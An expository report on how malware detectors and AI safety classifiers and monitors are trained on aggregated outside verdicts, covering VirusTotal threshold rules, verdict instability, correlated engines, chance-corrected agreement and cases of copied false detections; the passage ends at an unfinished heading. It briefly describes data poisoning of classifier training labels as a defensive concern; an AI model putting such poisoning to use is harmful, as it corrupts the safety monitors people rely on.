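# Trusting aggregated third-party labels when training AI safety classifiers and monitors

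## How outside verdicts become training labels

Developers train machine-learning models to separate dangerous material from harmless material using examples that already have a label, such as "malicious" or "safe". Few developers produce all their labels themselves. Many take them from antivirus scanners, public datasets, user reports or other AI models, and often merge several sources into one label. Malware detection has worked this way for about twenty years. Developers now do much the same when they build AI safety classifiers (also called filters or guard models), which mark prompts, outputs or files as allowed or not, and monitors, which track an AI system's behaviour and flag what needs review.

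### One file's path

VirusTotal, a scanning website now owned by Google, has run since June 2004, according to Virus Bulletin (2018). When someone uploads an unfamiliar program, about seventy antivirus engines examine it. Each returns a verdict, which is the judgment one scanner, model or person gives on one item before any judgments are combined. The user sees how many engines flagged the file, such as 44 out of 60. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the results also go to the companies whose engines took part, which use them to improve their own products.

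A dataset builder then turns the verdicts into labels. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled *EMBER2024* from 3.2 million files that users first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They fetched each file's report within a day of submission and again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file benign if no engine flagged it in a rescan 30 or more days after submission, and malicious if five or more engines without known business ties flagged it. They discarded everything in between. This procedure relies on a threshold rule, which labels an item malicious if at least *t* sources flag it (here, *t* = 5). The result is an aggregated label, meaning one label made from several verdicts.

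Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but that later drew enough flags to be labelled malicious. A builder who relied on the first day's reports would have labelled all of them benign.

The finished dataset labels each file with a single digit, 1 for malicious. A detector is trained with that digit as the correct answer, whether or not anyone examined the file.

VirusTotal's *I am experiencing a false positive* states that the service aggregates data from independent vendors and produces no scanning verdicts of its own, so it cannot change a detection. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* adds that a count of 1/60 or even 5/60 does not automatically mean a file is bad, that 0/60 does not always mean it is good, and that the decision belongs to the user. Under the EMBER2024 rule, five flags are also enough to label a file "malicious", although the five engines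 must be unrelated.

VirusTotal's claim to issue no verdicts holds for the engine count, which dataset builders normally use, but not for everything on a report page. Since 2023 VirusTotal has run Code Insight, an AI feature that does issue verdicts. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports a one-day trial on 9,981 new Apple programs in which Code Insight flagged 164 as malicious, while the antivirus engines together flagged 67.

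Individual verdicts also mean less than they appear to. VirusTotal's *File Analyses* defines "undetected" as no opinion about the file and "harmless" as a judgment that the file is not malicious. Timeouts and unsupported file types have separate categories. VirusTotal also notes that vendors often configure their engines specially for the service, with stronger heuristics or test versions of signatures, so a verdict under a vendor's name may differ from what the vendor's commercial product would return.

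### The same path for a safety classifier

A typical guard model reads a prompt, and sometimes the reply, and returns a verdict based on a list of hazards. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on WildGuardTrain, a public collection of 86,759 items. They used its safe and unsafe labels unchanged and described them as human-annotated. However, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), who built the collection, report in *WildGuard* that most of its items are synthetic and that they relied on GPT-4's labels for these, with a human check of 500 items. OpenAI's moderation service labelled the prompts from real conversations, and only a minority of items came from older datasets written by human annotators.

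Training GLiGuard also required harm categories, which WildGuardTrain lacks. Zaratiana and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to assign them to items already marked unsafe, while items marked safe were categorized as "benign" by default. If GPT-4 had marked a harmful prompt as safe, the prompt would have entered the new dataset with both the wrong safety label and the wrong category.

Other developers train their classifiers on another model's outputs instead of the public labels. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes small classifiers trained on the outputs of Llama Guard 3, a larger guard model.

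A monitor can use outside verdicts without a training step. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced an outside AI scanner that marks code-editor extensions as benign, suspicious or malicious. Two months earlier, VirusTotal had described an experimental plug-in that looks up the files an AI agent writes and adds the verdicts to the agent's context. Any error in those verdicts then feeds directly into the agent's decision.

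These paths all produce silver labels, which are automated labels that stand in for reference labels and whose error rate is unknown. None of the paths includes a reference label, which is a label established by evidence independent of the sources being tested, such as expert analysis. Published work uses these terms more loosely. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021) uses "reference labels without ground truth confidence" for what this report calls silver labels. The "gold standard" dataset in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) also has silver labels, because it consists of synthetic items whose intended categories were confirmed by at least two of three language models.

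### Why developers use outside labels

The first reason is volume. AV-TEST's *Malware* reports over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. VirusTotal receives more than two million samples a day, and Quintero and colleagues estimate that even large operations manually reverse-engineer fewer than 1% of new files.

Expert labelling is too slow and costly to close that gap. *MOTIF* (2021), a malware dataset with expert-backed labels, took them from published threat reports because manual analysis of a large collection "quickly becomes intractable". *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* goes further, concluding that no malware collection can be both up to date and fully expert-labelled. Collecting third-party verdicts also takes time, though less. Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) built *MH-1M*, a dataset of 1,340,515 Android apps, and found that one VirusTotal access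 key allowed fewer than 200 fresh analyses a day, so a single key would need more than eighteen years to refresh the whole set.

Coverage is the remaining reason. Large security companies collect malware from their customers' machines, while academic groups and small firms have no equivalent source. Even the large companies do not rely only on what they see themselves. Canto (2011) described antivirus laboratories running batteries of their competitors' products. Coverage is similarly hard to achieve in AI safety. The training corpus in *DT-Guard* (2026) holds about 812,000 prompt-level and response-level samples. At one minute per sample, a single pass by human annotators would take roughly 13,500 hours.

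### How builders combine verdicts

Builders mostly choose among four kinds of rule: a threshold, a majority, a vote within a trusted subset, and a weighted vote. The choice can decide the label. In a hypothetical example, ten scanners, A to J, check a file. Scanners A, B, D and H return "malicious", and the other six return "undetected".

| Rule | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, *t* = 3 | 4 flags, 3 needed | malicious |
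| Threshold, *t* = 5 | 4 flags, 5 needed | benign |
| Two-sided threshold, as Joyce and colleagues use | more than 0, fewer than 5 | none; the builder discards the file |
| Majority | 4 of 10 | benign |
| Trusted subset: two of A, B and C | 2 of 3 | malicious |
| Weighted vote, A to C count double | 6 of 13 points | benign |
| Weighted vote, A to C count fourfold | 10 of 19 points | malicious |

The verdicts are the same in every row. Smaller decisions also change the result. If D runs A's engine under licence, a builder who counts only unrelated engines has three flags instead of four, too few to meet a threshold of four. If scanners I and J had timed out, the vote among the remaining eight would be tied. If "undetected" means no opinion, as VirusTotal defines it, the builder could fairly read the verdicts as four votes to none.

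There is no agreed value of *t*. According to *EMBERSim* (2023), more than 40 vendors flagged each malicious sample in the earlier EMBER data, whereas five are enough in EMBER2024. Bragança and colleagues suggest that one or two flags may be a false alarm and that researchers generally accept eight or more. Raising the threshold keeps one engine's mistake from deciding a label, but it also misses malware that few engines recognise yet.

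Discarding the files on which engines disagree gives cleaner labels, but it also removes those files from the test set, so a detector's score shows little about how it handles them. *MOTIF* raises a related concern about majority voting, which is that the samples most engines agree on are probably the easiest. On its expert-labelled files, majority voting named the correct malware family 62.10% of the time. Naming a family is harder than telling malicious files from benign ones, so this figure does not measure accuracy on the simpler task.

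Trusted subsets and weights depend on an earlier judgment about who deserves trust. For example, VirusTotal's *Reports* describes a community score in which registered users vote on a file and each vote is weighted by the voter's reputation. Unless such weights are backed by reference labels, they reflect voters' reputations more than their accuracy.

### Noise, poisoning and different questions

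A disputed or wrong label can have three quite different causes.

Label noise means wrong labels that nobody added on purpose. In the Apple trial, Microsoft's engine flagged 30 harmless files; Microsoft confirmed the mistake and corrected its signatures thirteen days later. A builder who collected reports in the meantime with *t* = 1 would have stored 30 wrong labels.

Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples or labels in training data to change what a model learns. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker does not control the labels, so a trustworthy labeller is not a complete defence. A low average error rate is weak reassurance against poisoning because accidental errors may fall anywhere, while an attacker puts errors where they are useful.

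The third cause of disagreement is that sources apply different criteria, so they may disagree without any of them being wrong. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, flagged three files in the Apple trial as cracked software. This was correct under its own policy, although manual review found no inherently malicious behaviour. VirusTotal (2012), in a post first written in 2007, explained that products guarding a network's edge may use more aggressive heuristics than desktop products because false alarms are less visible there.

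Safety datasets have the same difficulty. When Zaratiana and colleagues inspected their classifier's apparent errors, they found fragments such as "Are you doing well today?" that the Aegis 2.0 dataset labels unsafe. The annotators had judged whole conversations, of which the classifier saw only one line. Datasets also differ in their definitions. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports that safety datasets give similar violations different names, and that mapping their labels directly onto one shared list introduces mismatches and noise.

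The effect may be visible in test scores. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) used the same method to train a model on each of three public datasets, then tested each model on all three using F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Each model did best on the test set that matched its training data. On ToxicChat, the model trained on that dataset scored 83.69, while the other two scored 70.38 and 69.25. The datasets differ in their prompts as well as their labels, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to conflicting definitions.

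Extra votes can reduce noise if the voters err independently. They help little when the voters apply different policies, because the majority then only shows which policy is more common. *DT-Guard* keeps some of the disagreement by using a model to relabel items from public datasets and marking an item "Borderline" when repeated votes split. Relabelling alone cannot show which label was right. In *Protect* (2025), a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels. The paper treats most of these changes as corrections, but the percentage only measures how often the teacher disagreed with the original labels.

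### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is a poor measure when one answer is rare. If two scanners each flag 5% of files at random, independently, they will both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of files and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. They will agree on 90.5% of files even though neither has detected anything.

Chance-corrected agreement removes this effect. The usual measure for two sources is Cohen's kappa,

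κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each source gives each answer. For the two random scanners both values are 0.905, and kappa is zero. Had they agreed on 97% of files while still flagging 5% each, kappa would be (0.97 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.68. Perfect agreement gives 1.

The same raw percentage can therefore correspond to very different values of kappa. In the check of 500 WildGuard items, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority on 92% of items for prompt harm. Kappa would be 0.84 if both sources had marked half the prompts harmful, but about 0.16 if both had marked 5%. Rao and colleagues balanced their data between harmful and benign prompts, which makes the higher value more plausible. For their separate test set, they did publish a corrected figure, Fleiss' kappa, a related measure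 for more than two raters. The three human annotators agreed only moderately about harm, with a kappa of 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for replies, compared with 0.72 on whether a reply was a refusal.

Kappa measures agreement, not correctness. If one scanner copies another, their kappa is 1, but the second verdict adds no evidence about the file.

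## Measurements of antivirus disagreement and change

Several research groups have collected VirusTotal reports in bulk to measure how much antivirus engines disagree and how often their verdicts change. Their results show how much a label depends on the file itself rather than on the builder's rule and collection date.

### One set of apps, two malware sets

Hurier, Allix and colleagues (2016), in *On the Lack of Consensus in Anti-Virus Decisions*, obtained reports from 66 engines on 2,063,674 Android apps, most of them from Google Play. They built two malware sets from these reports, each using a rule from published research. The first rule counted an app as malicious if any engine flagged it, which gave 689,209 apps. The second rule consulted only ten popular engines, required two flags, and dropped any app that an engine had described as adware, which gave 44,615. Two researchers with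 the same apps and reports could therefore train on malware sets that differ fifteenfold in size. Part of the gap is due to policy, since only the second rule excludes adware.

The number of apps flagged varied widely between engines. One flagged 367,435 apps and another flagged none, and nine engines produced as many flags as the other 57 combined. Hurier and colleagues found that for each of the 21 engines with the most detections, fewer than 16% of its flags fell on apps that no other engine had flagged. Engines that flagged relatively few apps had the highest proportions of these lone flags, all of which a rule of *t* = 1 accepts.

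*An Analysis of Android Malware* found similarly little overlap between engines. Across 2.47 million malware samples, the share flagged by any two engines did not exceed 52%. Neither overlap figure is an error rate, because without reference labels for millions of apps, a flag from only one engine may be a false alarm or an early detection.

### A year of daily rescans

*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed record of how verdicts change. It begins with a survey of 115 conference papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of these, 93 explained how they turned verdicts into labels, and 82 of the 93 used a threshold. Fifty papers set *t* = 1. Ten relied on a hand-picked group of trusted engines, but the groups differed. One paper used five engines, only two of which appeared on another paper's list.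 Of the 115 papers, 104 took a single snapshot of the verdicts and did not allow for later changes.

To see what a single scan misses, Zhu and colleagues sampled 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. They chose the sample so that about half the files had at least one flag that day and the rest had none. They had VirusTotal rescan every file daily until 30 September 2019 and analysed about 342 million verdicts from 65 engines.

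They counted a flip whenever an engine's verdict on a file differed from its previous one, and found 2,571,809 flips, less than 1% of all verdicts. But 65 engines scanned each file, so on the average file some engine flipped roughly every second day. Flip counts varied widely over the whole period, from fewer than ten for nearly half the files to 1,054 for one file. Three engines (AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE) produced about a third of the total.

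About 68% of the flips belonged to pairs in which the engine changed its verdict and then changed it back at the next scan. Zhu and colleagues call these "hazard flips", a term borrowed from digital circuits, where a hazard is a momentary glitch in the output. If 1 stands for malicious and 0 for not malicious, the sequence 0, 1, 0 contains two hazard flips. A researcher who scanned the file only on the middle day would record the glitch as the engine's verdict.

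VirusTotal's responses usually give each engine's version number and the date of its last update, which allowed Zhu and colleagues to sort the flips by probable cause:

- About 67% followed an update to the engine. This is how scanning should work, since vendors add detections and withdraw mistaken ones.
- About 3% probably arose because VirusTotal runs several copies of each engine and does not update them all at once. On one day this produced hazards on 3,739 files from a single engine, CrowdStrike's.
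- About 15% occurred although the engine had the same version and the same update date on both days. Zhu and colleagues had no good explanation for these.
- The remaining 15% lacked the version data needed to tell.

Waiting for verdicts to settle was a poor remedy. Kantchelian and colleagues had assumed that verdicts become stable four weeks after submission. In the new data, only 9.37% of files had no verdict changes from any of the 65 engines between day 50 and the end of the study. The share was the same when counted from day 1, and it matches the share of files that no engine ever flagged (1,352 files), so virtually no file that was ever flagged had settled by day 50. The share of stable files rose steeply after about day 350, mainly because little time remained for a verdict to flip.

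Dropping the 15 most changeable engines helped more, raising the share of files that were stable from day 1 to 43.19%. Keeping only the five steadiest engines raised it to 88.05%. Steadiness does not guarantee quality, however, since one of those five, Avast-Mobile, never flagged any files.

### Thresholds that keep a label stable

Aggregated labels often settled even though the individual verdicts behind them rarely did. For each aggregation rule, Zhu and colleagues counted the files whose label changed at least once during the 396 days.

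| Rule | Files whose label changed |
|---|---|
| *t* = 1 | 41.6% |
| *t* = 1, after removing hazard flips | 14.3% |
| *t* = 2 | 3.1% |
| any *t* from 2 to 31 | under 10% |
| any *t* from 2 to 39 | under 30% |
| *t* = 40 | 30.2% |
| *t* = 50 | 45.0% |
| *t* = 1, counting only nine "reputable" engines | 1.8% |
| *t* = 1, counting only Kaspersky and Symantec | 3.8% |

Requiring two flags instead of one removed more than nine tenths of the unstable labels, and any threshold across a wide middle range worked tolerably well. A label changes only when the total number of flags crosses the threshold, *t*. If 30 engines flag a file, three can drop their flags and two others can add theirs, and the total will still be far above a threshold of five. With *t* = 1, a single new flag is enough to make an unflagged file "malicious". With *t* = 40, many widely detected programs have totals close to the threshold,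 so ordinary fluctuation repeatedly changes their labels.

More than half of the 93 papers used a rule that was among the least stable. Builders who keep it can remove most of the instability by scanning each file on three consecutive days and discarding the glitches. Zhu and colleagues recommend this in any case, but they see little benefit in following verdicts for months.

The percentages depend on the sample. Half of these files started with no flags, and a collection with more borderline files would show more changes at every threshold. A shorter check on 2,071 new Android apps over 46 days had broadly similar results. Hazard flips again made up most of the total, and about 60% of the apps had no flips. But the engines ranked differently. Microsoft's engine accounted for 41% of the Android flips, so a list of "steady" engines drawn up for Windows files would not apply to Android apps.

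### Engines that vote together

Using a threshold assumes that every flag is a separate piece of evidence. To test that assumption, Zhu and colleagues compared how the engines' verdicts changed over time. They split each engine's verdicts on each file into seven-day blocks. For each block, they recorded the number of flips in each direction and the longest unbroken run of each verdict. They then grouped the engines with the most similar records.

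Sixteen of the 65 engines fell into five groups with closely matching verdict histories. In the largest group, which consisted of BitDefender, GData, ESET-NOD32, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan, a typical pair had nearly identical histories on 98% of the files. The figure was 97% for a second group, which contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines. The other three groups were pairs with an obvious connection, such as AVG and Avast, which had merged into one company.

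Files that no engine flags raise these similarity scores, as they do raw agreement. They cannot fully explain the groups, because the other 49 engines scanned the same files and did not form any.

The six engines in the largest group can therefore meet a dataset builder's threshold of five by themselves, even if they contribute little more evidence than one engine would. Zhu and colleagues advise treating such flags as redundant votes and giving them less weight. EMBER2024's rule partly does this by counting only engines without known business ties. Ownership is an incomplete guide to which votes are redundant, however, because Microsoft, Cyren and McAfee were separate companies. *ClarAVy* (2025) argues that tools that merge engines' verdicts into a malware family name must also account for correlations between products, and that existing tools use strategies that are either naive or too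 slow for large datasets.

*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) summarises an earlier study by Kantchelian and colleagues of 734,000 programs and roughly 80 engines, which also found strongly correlated groups but no overall consensus. Correlation does not prove that one vendor copies another because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, several engines may react to the same outside blacklist at different speeds.

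### Tests on files with known labels

Disagreement sets a minimum on the amount of error, but none of these measurements shows which engine is right. Suppose 10 engines flag a file, 55 do not, and all of them define malware in the same way. If the file is harmless, 10 engines are wrong, and if it is malicious, 55 are. At least 10 are therefore wrong, but the verdicts don't show which group it is. Similarly, a flip shows that an engine was wrong on one of two days, unless the vendor changed its policy in between, but it doesn't show which day.

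Reference labels can resolve this question, so Zhu and colleagues built a small set of 356 files with known labels. The engines had already seen well-known malware, so the researchers made 120 new variants of four ransomware programs using obfuscation software, which makes a program's code hard to read. They ran each variant to confirm that it was still harmful. Legitimate developers also use such software to protect their code, so the researchers made another 80 obfuscated files from two harmless programs, a sorting program and a text editor. The last 156 files were ordinary harmless programs, most of which they compiled from open-source code.

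The engines raised almost no false alarms on the ordinary harmless programs. However, about three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the obfuscated harmless files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of these files. Many engines apparently treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. By the last day, 75.4% of engines detected nearly all of one batch of ransomware, but only 24.6% detected nearly all of the other, although both batches came from the same four programs.

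Engines with a good reputation did not reliably do better. Zhu and colleagues examined nine engines that earlier papers had hand-picked as "reputable." Several of these, including Microsoft, McAfee and Symantec, detected most of the ransomware but also flagged most of the obfuscated harmless files. Kaspersky avoided most of those false alarms, but so did the less prominent Jiangmin and Zillya. F-Secure, another of the nine, had below-average accuracy and tended to change its verdicts after other engines had changed theirs. Most of the nine did, however, have steadier verdicts than average.

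On the known files, any threshold *t* from about 2 to 15 separated ordinary harmless programs well from the ransomware. When the harmless files were obfuscated, only thresholds between about 45 and 55 kept precision (the share of files labelled malicious that really are) above 95% while still catching half of the ransomware. Thresholds that high gave some of the least stable labels in the year-long sample, so no single value of *t* was both stable and accurate for obfuscated programs. Counting only the nine reputable engines did not solve the problem, because keeping precision above 90% still meant losing about half of the detections.

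All 120 malicious files descend from four ransomware programs, so the results show how engines handle obfuscated ransomware and are much weaker evidence about malware in general. The false-alarm figures for obfuscation have an even narrower basis, because the 80 obfuscated harmless files come from only two programs. The results for ordinary harmless programs are more reassuring, but a builder who collects files from the internet cannot assume that the harmless ones are free of obfuscation.

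Zhu and colleagues also used the known files to compare VirusTotal's engines with the desktop products of 36 vendors. On average, a vendor's two versions gave different verdicts on 25.4% of one ransomware batch and 29.2% of the other. For most vendors, the VirusTotal version caught more malware, while the desktop version raised fewer false alarms. The gap narrowed when the desktop products had an internet connection, which some need in order to query the vendor's servers.

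### Phishing verdicts

For web addresses, the difference was in the opposite direction. In *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (2019), Peng, Yang and colleagues tested 68 vendors on phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to collect passwords. They built the pages themselves, so they knew the correct answer. The main experiment used 36 sites, half imitating PayPal and half imitating the IRS, the US tax authority. They reserved one PayPal site and one IRS site for each of the 18 vendors that also offered their own scanner.

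For four weeks the researchers submitted every address to VirusTotal twice a week and read the stored verdicts every hour. In the second and fourth weeks they also submitted each address directly to its assigned vendor. At the start of the third week they replaced the phishing pages with blank ones.

Verdicts reached VirusTotal's database late. Some vendors detected the PayPal pages on the first day, but VirusTotal still returned "benign" for them until the researchers requested a second scan on the fourth day. VirusTotal collected the results of one scan only when someone requested the next. The researchers submitted a control site, which also imitated PayPal, only once, and its record stayed clean for all four weeks. A researcher who scanned an address once and looked up the result a month later would have stored a wrong label, even though vendors had already detected the page.

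Peng and colleagues also found eight vendors, including Google Safe Browsing, whose own scanner flagged a page that VirusTotal listed as benign for that vendor. After the next VirusTotal scan, only Netcraft's entry had changed to malicious. The researchers then submitted new pages directly to Netcraft, Forcepoint and Fortinet, one page each. All three vendors flagged them at once, but two later scans through VirusTotal still returned "benign". The researchers think VirusTotal probably runs reduced versions of these scanners.

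File engines on VirusTotal tended to catch more than the desktop products, but these phishing scanners caught less than the vendors' own services, so no general correction is possible. A builder who wants to know how a vendor's product would classify an item has to run the item through that product.

Only 15 of the 68 vendors flagged any of the 36 sites in the first two weeks, and the best of them flagged 26. The 18 PayPal sites had identical content under different addresses, yet the best vendors flagged only 14 of them. In the first week, at least ten vendors flagged each PayPal page, while no vendor flagged any IRS page through VirusTotal. The vendors agreed completely on the IRS pages and were all wrong, so no vote threshold could have produced the right label.

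After the researchers took the phishing pages down, the number of malicious verdicts did not fall, even after several rescans, so sites were still wrongly labeled malicious. One vendor, Avira, cleared all the PayPal sites it had flagged and then flagged them again at the next scan.

The experiment used only two page designs, on new addresses made of long random strings, and no real user visited them. Vendors that rely on reports from victims might do better on real attacks. The researchers also tested only one harmless page, which is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

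### When the set of scanners changes

The stability figures from the year of daily rescans cover only the 65 engines that were present throughout. VirusTotal added nine engines and removed four during those 13 months, and Zhu and colleagues excluded all 13 of those engines so that they could compare a fixed set. The set of engines behind ordinary VirusTotal reports changes over time, so the figures may not hold for a builder who applies a threshold to those reports.

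*Maat* (2020) tested thresholds under these less controlled conditions. It used Android apps already labeled by hand, with VirusTotal reports collected between 5 July and 8 November 2019. It scored the thresholds with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for correct and incorrect answers on both malicious and benign apps. On the newer apps, thresholds of three or four gave more accurate labels than a threshold of one or requiring half the engines to agree. But the accuracy of these rules shifted noticeably within the four months, most of all for recently developed apps. *Maat* concludes that no fixed threshold stays reliable for long, so researchers have to keep checking which value works best.

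A companion paper, *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020), traces part of the shift to changes in VirusTotal's set of scanners by comparing reports from 27 September and 8 November. Thresholds from three to six performed equally well on both dates for benign apps, but less well on the later date for malicious apps, because VirusTotal had removed scanners that had correctly flagged two of them. Two apps are a small basis for estimating how often this happens, but removing an engine that flags a file always lowers the file's total. A file close to the threshold can then change label even though neither the file nor any vendor's opinion of it has changed.

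These results are compatible with the favourable finding about thresholds. A sensible threshold keeps most daily changes in verdicts from changing the labels while the panel of engines is fixed, but the builder needs to test it again when the panel changes. *Maat* also notes that VirusTotal does not rescan stored apps unless a user asks, so two apps in one dataset may have verdicts from different panels. A poor threshold can also mislead researchers. According to *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, they may reject a promising detector because the labels are wrong, or gain false confidence in a weak one that happens to fit them.

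### Larger samples and longer periods

Later studies used millions of files rather than thousands. *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) revisits the subject of the daily rescans with a far larger collection. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) analyzes VirusTotal's file feed, the stream of reports that it sells to subscribers, from December 2020 to December 2021. The data cover 328 million reports on 235 million files.

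Data from the feed confirm that verdicts keep changing after the first scan. About 600,000 files had no flags when they first arrived but later received at least four. The median delay was 7 days, but some files took much longer, which raised the mean to 23.8 days. These files made up only 0.3% of new submissions. Van Liebergen and colleagues consider that a conservative estimate because they had only one report for 82% of all files and could not have seen those verdicts change. PDF documents were more than twice as common among the late detections as in the whole feed.

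Removing glitches requires several scans close together, as in the daily rescans, but most files in the feed had no second scan during the year.

The threshold mattered here too, though less than for the Android apps. Based on their first reports, 47% of new files counted as malicious at *t* = 1 and 41% at *t* = 4. Van Liebergen and colleagues also found 190,000 files that no engine had flagged but that closely matched the structure of other files, most of which several engines had flagged. They describe the unflagged files as likely malware that every engine missed. Structural resemblance is weaker evidence than expert analysis, but it does not depend on the engines' verdicts on the unflagged files.

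Error rates measured on VirusTotal may not apply elsewhere, because its files are not a representative sample of what people have on their computers. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal's feed with records from tens of millions of devices belonging to a security vendor's customers, and found no overlap between the ten most common malware families in each.

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) has the longest record, covering 1,008,381 Android apps dating from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. It labels apps by the number of antivirus flags stored in AndroZoo, a research archive of apps. Apps with no flags count as benign, those with four or more count as malware, and those with one to three are discarded. *LAMDA* then compares the archived results for malware with newer ones from VirusTotal and sorts the apps by whether they gained flags, lost flags, kept the same number,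 or now count as benign. An app in the last group would be labeled malware in a dataset built from the archive but benign in one built from the newer VirusTotal results.

The malware set in LAMDA is sensitive to the threshold *t*. Raising *t* from four to five removes 12% of the set, and raising it to ten removes 58%. In the earlier years, totals of five to seven flags were the most common, but from 2022 onward most detected apps had low totals, so a fixed threshold is stricter for recent apps. Haque and colleagues suggest that malware may have become better at evading detection, or that vendors may have changed their criteria, but flag counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

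Stricter labels did not reliably improve detectors' scores. Haque and colleagues trained and tested the same models at every threshold from 4 to 13. On apps from the training period, the F1 score of one widely used model, LightGBM, varied between 0.69 and 0.86 with no clear trend.

Haque and colleagues built LAMDA mainly to study how detectors age. A LightGBM detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 reached an F1 score of 97.5 out of 100 on other apps from those two years, but averaged 47.2 on apps from 2018 to 2025. They attribute the decline to changes in the apps and in the malware, which is plausible given how much Android software has changed. But the test labels for the later years also come from a different set of engines and from lower flag counts. Without reference labels for those years, we cannot tell how much of the decline is due to the detector and how much to the labels.

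## Documented cases of copied and manipulated verdicts

Matching verdict histories alone cannot show whether one vendor copied another. Stronger evidence comes from cases in which someone planted a wrong verdict or a misleading file and others recorded what happened next. Most reports of these cases come from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, so it matters who made each report.

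### False detections that spread

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it. This account comes from *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist.

Kaspersky repeated the test in January 2010 for journalists visiting Moscow. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and re-uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten falsely marked files. Kaspersky then gave the journalists the samples so they could check for themselves.

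The ten unmarked files could have served as a control. If other vendors had flagged them too, the likely cause would have been something about the files themselves rather than Kaspersky's verdict. Securelist reports no result for these files. It acknowledges that aggressive heuristics probably produced some of the flags, but says that other vendors' verdicts clearly influenced part of the result.

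Kaspersky blamed the copying on the way magazines tested antivirus products. Some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, far more than the testers could examine, so the testers decided which files were malicious partly by running several scanners. A vendor that correctly passed a harmless file could then lose points because its competitors had flagged it. Copying competitors' verdicts was therefore commercially safer, even when those verdicts were wrong. Kaspersky acknowledged that it had also detected some files because of other scanners.

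Harley and Canto (2011) mocked the same circularity in *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning*. They described a supposedly independent test in which the tester submits presumed malware to VirusTotal to see which products detect it, then validates the samples by submitting them to VirusTotal again.

ESET, a Slovak competitor that had not flagged the files, disputed how much the demonstration proved. Its research team replied on its blog, WeLiveSecurity, that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the ten files. At least one had flagged all ten, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner, which ESET considered defensible as a short-term measure. ESET added that a VirusTotal report shows verdicts at a single moment, so it can include a mistaken one that an analyst is about to withdraw. A later conference paper, *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018), still listed the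 site's suitability for comparative testing as a myth.

These objections lower the estimate of how many vendors copied, but they do not show that none did, because "up to 14" was always a maximum and ESET did not deny that some vendors had followed Kaspersky. ESET also raised the possibility of a side effect, since at least two products had reportedly begun to flag a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings. If Kaspersky's false detections were the cause, the error had spread to a file outside the test.

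The two companies soon settled most of their differences. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and David Harley of ESET jointly wrote that false verdicts could pass from vendor to vendor and bias comparative tests. They did not blame VirusTotal, whose operators had never endorsed using it to validate samples. ESET had earlier called the problem "non-validation" and cited a test whose organisers "validated" samples by checking whether four or more scanners flagged them, the same rule a dataset builder applies by setting *t* = 4.

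Accounts of the 2010 test differ on how many files were created and by whom. Reuters wrote in 2015 that Kaspersky had created ten files, probably counting only those with false detections. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, attributed the ten files to the German magazine. Kaspersky's accounts from 2010 and 2015 both give 20 files, and the 2010 account describes the magazine's single-file test as a separate event. The 2010 account is the most detailed and the closest in time to the test, but Kaspersky is an interested party.

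### A wrong name that travelled

A case from the following months gives clearer evidence of copying. In March 2010 the Spanish vendor Panda published a harmless program that let customers check whether their product could reach Panda's servers, and configured those servers to flag it. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* lists the dates on which other engines began flagging it too.

Symantec's engine first marked the file as suspicious because few people had it. On 20 March Kaspersky's engine misidentified it as Bredolab, an unrelated family of backdoor programs. By mid-May another 22 engines on Panda's list had flagged the file, and 14 of them also called it Bredolab. Three entries belong to McAfee and two to Trend Micro, so not all are independent.

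The shared name is stronger evidence of copying than the number of flags. Several heuristics could independently flag a small, unusual program, but they would be unlikely to assign it to the same wrong family. Copying verdicts, or training automated systems on them, explains the pattern much better. The source of each engine's label still can't be determined from the list, because a vendor could have copied the name from any engine that had already used it.

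Panda concluded that vendors should not accept other companies' verdicts without deeper analysis, and that vendors whose verdicts others copy should take care not to introduce errors. Kaspersky had complained in January about competitors that copied its verdicts, and within two months its own mistaken detection was spreading in the same way. It had withdrawn the detection by early June.

### Dr.Web's test

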